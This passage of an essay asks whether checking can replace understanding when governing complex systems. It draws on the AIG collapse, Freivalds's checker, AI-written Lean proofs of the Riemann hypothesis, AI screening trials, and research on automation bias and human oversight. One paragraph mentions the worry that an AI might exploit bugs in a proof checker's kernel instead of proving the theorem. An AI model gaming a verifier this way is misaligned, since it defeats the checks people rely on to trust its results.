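AIG's trouble came from the combined effect of its contracts, even though each bank that had bought its protection could think itself safe. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash if the market value of the securities fell far enough, or if its own credit rating did, even if nobody had defaulted. A general fall in prices would therefore bring demands from many banks at once. Several of AIG's top executives told the Commission that they had not known about these terms until the demands began in 2007. John Reich, who headed the agency that supervised the group, said that even in September 2008 he had no idea what AIG owed on the contracts. That month the Federal Reserve, the American central bank,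 had to rescue AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion.

Some people did warn officials. Between 2000 and 2007, some 11,000 property appraisers signed a petition to officials in Washington, complaining that lenders pressed them to overstate house values. Consumer groups had warned the Federal Reserve about abusive loans since the late 1990s. It had been able to restrict such loans since 1994 but didn't issue broad rules until July 2008. These warnings failed because the people who received them did too little. Many of the people harmed gave no warning. While prices were rising, borrowers who couldn't keep up with their payments could usually sell or take out a new loan, so many didn't yet know they were victims, and the factory workers who lost their jobs in 2009 had no loan to complain about.

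In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth asked economists in London why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. A group convened by the British Academy replied the following summer that many people had foreseen parts of it. The group mainly blamed a "failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

That explanation slightly understates the bankers' responsibility, since some of them knew the loans were bad and carried on because they were earning bonuses. A better view of the whole system would not have stopped them. But supervisors who knew what AIG might owe in total could have pressed it to hold more cash or stop selling protection. To learn that, they needed to add up one firm's promises and read the terms, which is far less than understanding the financial system.

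### What the members have to share

A group can govern a system that none of its members fully understands, provided they all understand a few of the same things. They need to know the group's goal well enough to notice when one part's success is harming the whole. A lender that beat its sales target in 2006 was succeeding by its own measure, and its managers had no reason to ask what happened to the loans after they sold them.

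A group also needs to know who is responsible for problems that cross the boundaries between its members' areas. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators to look for risks that each might miss alone. Its job resembles that of the evaluator on a ship's navigation team, who takes no part in the calculations and can check the results by looking out of the window. But most of the council's voting members run the agencies whose work they would have to criticise, and they depend heavily on what those agencies and the banks report.

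Finally, members need signs of failure that they can recognise before anyone has explained the cause, such as the plotter's large triangle or a simple ratio of a bank's capital to its assets. Such a sign is useful only if the person who sees it can get others to act. On the aircraft carriers La Porte studied, any sailor who saw a danger could do this.

Regulators can also look for signs of failures that would hit many firms at once. In spring 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital. It could do this without tracing every connection between the banks, but it had to choose the recession, and a poor choice leaves every bank untested against the same danger. In the early 2020s the main scenario combined a deep recession with very low interest rates. Interest rates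 rose sharply instead, which cut the value of the bonds that many banks held, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which the tests did not yet cover, collapsed within two days.

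## Can a result be trusted because it was checked, though nobody understands it?

The Federal Reserve could find out which banks were short of capital without tracing every connection between them. People can often check a result this way even when they could not have produced it and can't explain it. Where such checks are good enough, the people in charge don't need to understand the system that produced the result, and the second step of the argument fails.

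### A quick test for a long calculation

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a more surprising example, a quick way to check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers.

The ordinary way to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in the result, or a billion in all. Suppose somebody claims that a matrix C is the product. Freivalds's checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the same column. Each of these three products takes a million multiplications, so the check takes three million. If C is right, the two answers always agree.

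If C is wrong, they may still agree by luck. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but someone claims that the last entry is 21. The checker could pick any of four columns:

| Random column | A × (B × column) | C × column | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | no |
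| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | yes |

The error shows up only when the second digit is 1, because that digit multiplies the wrong entry. In matrices of any size, changing the digit that multiplies a wrong entry changes the gap between the two answers, so the gap can't be zero both before and after the change. At least half of all possible columns therefore reveal the error. Twenty checks with fresh random columns have at most a 1 in 2^20 (1,048,576) chance of missing it. They take 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of the work of computing the product, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone arrived at C.

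Checkers can do more if they can ask questions. A colour-blind man can test a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who saw no difference would have to guess, with less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty right answers, the man is convinced that the colours differ, though he still can't see the difference.

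Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with little computing power can use one to test a far more powerful prover's claims about a huge range of problems. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a board game such as Hex. A written strategy would need a reply to every possible line of play and could be far too long to read. But the checker could catch a false claim almost every time by asking a fairly short series of random questions. The method works only for claims that people can put in exact mathematical form, and only if the prover can't predict the questions.

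### The four-colour dispute

Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about results that only a computer can check. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and nobody noticed that it was wrong for about ten years. In 1976 Appel and Haken, at the University of Illinois, reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. They acknowledged that nobody could verify the proof without a computer, and that it dismayed some mathematicians.

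The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly an experimental science. He reasoned that anyone who accepts the proof assumes that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which people know only from experience, just as they know that they can trust a telescope. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense, so the computer had changed nothing fundamental. Swart (1980) argued that mathematical truths do not depend on experience, however people arrive at them, though he also proposed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem.

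Another philosopher, Tyler Burge, later compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a minor result in the morning uses it in the afternoon without first testing her memory. Burge thought she was entitled to do so unless she had reason to doubt it, and that she could rely in the same way on a program that carries out her reasoning for her. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept Burge's view for the four-colour program because Appel and Haken knew exactly what it was doing at each stage.

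For someone deciding whether to rely on the theorem, how often each method goes wrong matters more than the kind of knowledge it provides. Kempe's proof could be checked without a computer, yet its readers missed his mistake for a decade. Four mathematicians published a simpler computer-assisted proof in the 1990s, but one of them, Thomas, still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes a later version, completed in 2005, in which a general proof-checking program verified every step. This removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem was true but did little to explain why it was true.

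### Seventeen million lines

Such a program checks a formal proof, which spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. The program accepts that "the square of six is even" follows from "the square of every even number is even" and "six is even" because the three sentences fit a permitted pattern. A longer proof takes more time to check but doesn't require more insight.

Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it. Writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal version of his proof took about 20 years of human labour and came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem,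 which AI had written in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, and came without a paper explaining it. Reading it at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 19 months. One program checked it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct.

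People still had to understand the statement that the files prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It is easy to write this in Lean without excluding zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version could pass, but other slips produce true, easily proved statements that have little to do with the intended theorem. In about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

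The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of it 16 months before the proof appeared. Experts had vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's files proved exactly that statement. By contrast, the statement of another recently formalised theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

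People also had to trust the program that checks the steps. Lean is designed so that only a small part of it, the kernel, has to be correct, however unreliable the source of the proof. But in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that they found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen one try unless someone asked it to. Running several checkers written by different people makes it less likely that one bug lets a false proof through, though a flaw in Lean's logic could affect them all. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided that the standard axioms of set theory are sound. This checker and the others all accepted Alpöge's proof.

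### What a certificate leaves out

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted it. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had begun a guide for human readers, but the 22 November draft was 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they could understand why.

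De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that people should be able to grasp, share and learn from a proof. "Empty" is too harsh, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those theorems now hold whether or not anyone reads the proof. Duede himself argued in 2024, together with Davey, that a transparent checker can give people knowledge from an AI whose workings they can't follow. But nobody can learn from a certificate how to use the proof's ideas on another problem.

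A result from October 2026 shows what people can do once they have those ideas. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and after decades of failing to find a much faster one, researchers assumed that none existed. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted it with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Any such reduction in the exponent makes the assumption false, even though this one would by itself save only about 1 per cent of the steps for a million numbers.

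Claude found the method without human input, after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The method calculates selected entries of a matrix product without calculating the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, figured out why Claude's worked, simplified and strengthened it, and adapted it to answer questions that arrive one at a time. Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

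Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different method for 3SUM and extended it to sums of five, seven or any other odd number of terms. A certificate would have shown both teams that Claude's method was right, but they needed to know the new idea before they could build on it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

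Researchers had believed the 3SUM assumption because every attempt to refute it had failed. Those failures were reasonable evidence, but not a proof. Doctors usually have to rely on this kind of evidence too, because no one can prove that a drug works by checking the steps of an argument.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used examples from medicine to defend opaque AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium for bipolar disorder since 1949 without being sure why it helps. London argued that for AI tools too, carefully testing how accurate they are matters more than explaining how they work, because plausible explanations in medicine are often wrong.

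After a heart attack, irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in an American trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, against 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The doctors had an explanation for why the drugs should save lives, and it took a count of deaths to show that they were wrong. The researchers did not have to identify every difference between patients, because assigning them at random makes the groups similar, on average, in everything except the treatment.

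Swedish researchers tested an AI system for breast screening in the same way. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other, the AI marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist normally read only the highest-scoring scans.

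Radiologists who used the AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for those who did not, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that they also had 44 per cent fewer readings. However, a higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which includes those that screening missed. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer of these. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that the new arrangement was no worse.

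Nobody needed to know how the AI recognised a tumour. But the trial tested one system, in Sweden, with radiologists making the decisions, so it does not show how well the AI would do on its own or after a major software update, or whether radiologists who use it for years will stay skilled enough to notice its mistakes.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Such an AI and a long computer simulation are both "epistemically opaque", to use the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its results are right. Duede and Davey argue that a trained neural network is opaque to everybody. Anyone with access can read the numbers inside it, but in general nobody can say what rule they encode.

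Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning it gives the right answer most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability: tests of the program and comparisons of its results with measurements, agreement among different models, the past success of similar methods, and the judgment of experts. Weather forecasting has all four. Few people could follow the calculations behind tomorrow's forecast, but forecasters compare thousands of predictions a year with the actual weather.

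A process can be reliable in general and useless when it matters most. If dangerous storms come on one day in a hundred, a program that never predicts one is right 99 per cent of the time. Whoever chooses the test therefore has to know which errors matter. The four kinds of evidence also depend on expert judgement. For example, an expert has to decide whether two simulations are different enough for their agreement to mean much. Reliability therefore reduces how much people need to understand, and some of what they still need to understand is the test rather than the process.

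A more serious objection is that a process can pass an honest test and become dangerous once people act on its results. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The most accurate program was a neural network. But a simpler program, trained on the same records, had produced a rule that people could read, which was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care.

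Both programs could be right about patients with asthma as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. If doctors had used the predictions to send these patients home, they would have removed the care that made the predictions true. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same rule, and they couldn't see what other rules it had learned. A randomised trial would have tested the decisions as well as the predictions, so it would eventually have revealed the problem, but some patients might have died first.

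### When a check is enough

Checking can replace understanding if people have a correct specification of what the result should do, a sound test of whether it does, test cases like those they will meet in use, and time to act if it fails. The asthma patients would have been in danger because the hospitals that supplied the records treated such patients differently than the program's users might have.

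A sound test has to catch bad results even when someone is trying to get them through. A cheat who knew in advance which random columns Freivalds's checker would pick could easily construct a wrong matrix that passed every time. Volkswagen exploited the official emissions test in a similar way, since the test followed a fixed routine. American regulators announced in 2015 that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect the test and run cleanly only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

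A check can give clear results and still end before a harm appears. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the hormone DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties, so a trial that ended at birth could not have detected the risk.

If the specification is wrong, a system can pass a perfect check and still do the wrong thing. In 1993 an Airbus landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in gusty wind. To keep pilots from using certain braking devices in the air, the specification required the software to block those devices until the wheels carried enough weight or were turning fast enough. The aircraft came down lightly on one side and its wheels slid on the water, so the devices started working about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died,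 although the software had done what its specification required.

Some government tasks have an exactly defined correct result. In an election, for example, the candidate with the most votes wins, so officials can check the outcome without understanding the software in the voting machines. Since 2017 Colorado has compared a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records before results become final. If the sample doesn't support the reported winner strongly enough, officials examine more ballots, and if necessary count them all by hand.

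Much of government has no such specification, because people disagree about what the result should be. Some American courts use programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and everyone agrees that these should be fair. Suppose that a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
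| Flagged people who will reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who won't reoffend but are flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, so the program is fair by one standard, but it is unfair by another, because a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica complained of the second kind of unfairness in COMPAS, a program used in Florida, and its maker replied that its flags were equally accurate across groups. Researchers then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can match the groups on all three of the accuracy of its flags, the share of non-reoffenders it flags and the share of reoffenders it misses. An auditor can check exactly whether a program meets either standard, but somebody first has to decide which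 one the courts should adopt.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, thought most public problems were like this. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they contrasted them with problems in mathematics or chess, where it is clear when someone has found a solution. Planners dealing with poverty can't state the problem fully without taking a view of its causes, since a shortage of jobs calls for different measures from a shortage of skills. They also never reach a point where they can say they have finished. To write a specification for such a problem, people need to understand a good deal about how the system works and the drawbacks of each choice.

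## How well do people supervise automatic systems?

When nobody can specify the right result exactly enough to check it, organisations often have a person watch the machine and step in if it goes wrong. This arrangement, known as human oversight, works only if the person notices a failure, understands it in time and still has the skill to deal with it. Psychologists have tested these abilities for decades, first in radar operators and pilots and more recently in doctors who use AI. Much of their research suggests that more reliable machines are harder to supervise.

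### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Mostly they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that both tasks can be harder than the work that was automated.

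Operators who take over from an automatic system need skill at running the process by hand. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target, as the volunteers in the simulated sugar factory did. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the system may have become a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

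Operators' understanding also fades, because people find it hard to recall what they seldom use. Lessons about a plant mean little to someone who has never run it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that much time.

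Watching an automatic system is hard because people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge thought that checking a computer's decisions could be an "impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. And if managers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why the operator should overrule it. Wiener had already warned that understanding might come too late. Bainbridge added that automation removes the practice through which people learn to understand a system.

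She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. The systems that need intervention least often may therefore require the most spending on training. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. For failures that take only seconds, she thought designers needed to provide a reliable automatic response. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

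### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the BEA, France's air-accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

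| Time since the autopilot switched off | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Flying level at about 35,000 feet | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | Climbing | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | One speed display becomes correct again | The second co-pilot has told the first several times to descend |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The first co-pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose further |
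| 1 minute 37 seconds | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | Nobody has identified the stall |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Pilots learn this in their first few hours of training. The original fault was also minor, and every speed display was correct again within about a minute. Even without the autopilot, the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if the pilot had just kept its wings steady. Air France had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, but neither co-pilot called for it.

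The cockpit made the problem hard to recognise. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and none of the many messages on the screen indicated that the speeds disagreed. Later, the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. The pilot needed to lower the nose, but doing so brought the warning back, and raising the nose silenced it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by pulling the nose up again.

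Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. One co-pilot had more than 6,500 flying hours, but neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the stall. The BEA concluded that training did not make up for the lack of manual flying at high altitude.

The pilots may never have had this skill, so the crash doesn't show that automation had eroded it. The crash also doesn't show that automation makes flying more dangerous, since airline travel has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Other crews had also lost their speed readings, failed to apply the procedure and dismissed stall warnings as false, but they had stayed close to their flight path and come to no harm. The pilots who crashed, like the operators at Three Mile Island, didn't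 understand a fault and made it far worse by acting on it.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the laboratory, he had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that the volunteers missed more signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could prevent much or all of this decline, but urging them to pay special attention made no difference.

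People's performance can start to decline in much less than half an hour. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on the screen a third of a second longer than the rest. Their detection rate starts to fall within three minutes.

Skinner and Giesbrecht also point out that a falling detection rate can have different causes. Suppose a factory inspector checks 100 parts an hour, ten of them faulty. In the first hour she catches nine faulty parts and wrongly rejects five good ones. If she later catches seven and wrongly rejects one, she has probably become more reluctant to reject parts, and her manager could help by telling her that false alarms do no harm. If she catches seven and wrongly rejects twelve, she has become worse at telling good parts from bad, and may need a rest or better lighting.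 In many experiments people raised so few false alarms that researchers could not tell these causes apart. Klein and Feltmate add that a watcher may have stopped looking for a while.

Some of the best-known experiments gave people about 30 signals an hour. Real supervisors may wait far longer for one, and the BEA notes that most pilots will come close to a stall only a few times in their careers. The experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to stay alert for a rare failure that doesn't set off an alarm. If there is an alarm, the supervisor doesn't have to keep watching, but then has to work out what is happening without having followed what led up to it.

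### Reacting before understanding

Researchers have studied how people take over from automatic systems most closely in simulated self-driving cars that ask the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. They were slower when they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road. Response times also vary widely. In Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who could take over when they felt ready, with no emergency, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

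A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people video clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. The viewers needed 7 to 12 seconds to learn where the cars were, and their judgements of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in the average response time and about 600 metres in 20 seconds.

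In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who took over from an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds' warning decided sooner but drove worse than drivers given seven. A fast response may therefore show only that drivers felt rushed, so designers who use average response times to decide how much warning to give will give too little. Drivers in a simulator also expect something to happen, unlike someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months.

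### Accepting the wrong answer

Many supervisors only review a machine's advice and never take over from it. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

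Experts do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
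|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists were much better at overruling wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at days when the suggestions were right could conclude that it no longer needed experts. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

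Training people to use AI may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received only sound advice scored 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent, although they were free to ignore it.

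It can be sensible to trust a machine that is nearly always right. If it makes one mistake in a thousand cases and each case takes two minutes to check, a reviewer spends about 33 hours finding one mistake. Few people could stay suspicious for that long, and most employers wouldn't pay them to do it. But the reviewer is there only to catch those rare mistakes, and one who stops checking will miss them.

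### Does using AI erode skill?

Until 2025, there was little direct evidence from medicine for Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction.

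| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, without it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, trials comparing doctors with and without AI may overstate the AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it may already be performing worse than they used to.

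But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres that found the most adenomas at first also declined most, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived. This could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the workload had changed. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against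 concluding that AI alone was responsible.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. A more recent trial in Norway did not find such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

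The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after giving it up. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill. But the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is close to the Polish result. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

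AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. The effect on skill may depend on whether people use a machine to check their own judgement or to avoid forming one. None of these studies followed doctors for the ten or twenty years over which a profession might lose its skills, the loss that worried Bainbridge most.

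### Do explanations restore understanding?

Showing supervisors how a machine reaches its answers doesn't always help them catch the wrong ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with advice from a computer model. Some saw the model's short formula as well as its estimate, while others saw only the estimate. Those who saw the formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. People call both abilities comprehension, but a supervisor needs to be able to notice mistakes.

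Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested another kind of explanation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own, about 76 per cent with advice from a sound AI, and about 62 per cent with advice from a deliberately biased one. When the biased AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was about 64 per cent, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

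Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), had people solve mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI marked its proposed route, because following a route is much easier than finding one. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the clinician still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the highlight makes sense.

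*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, like the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial. But on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained itself made no clear difference.

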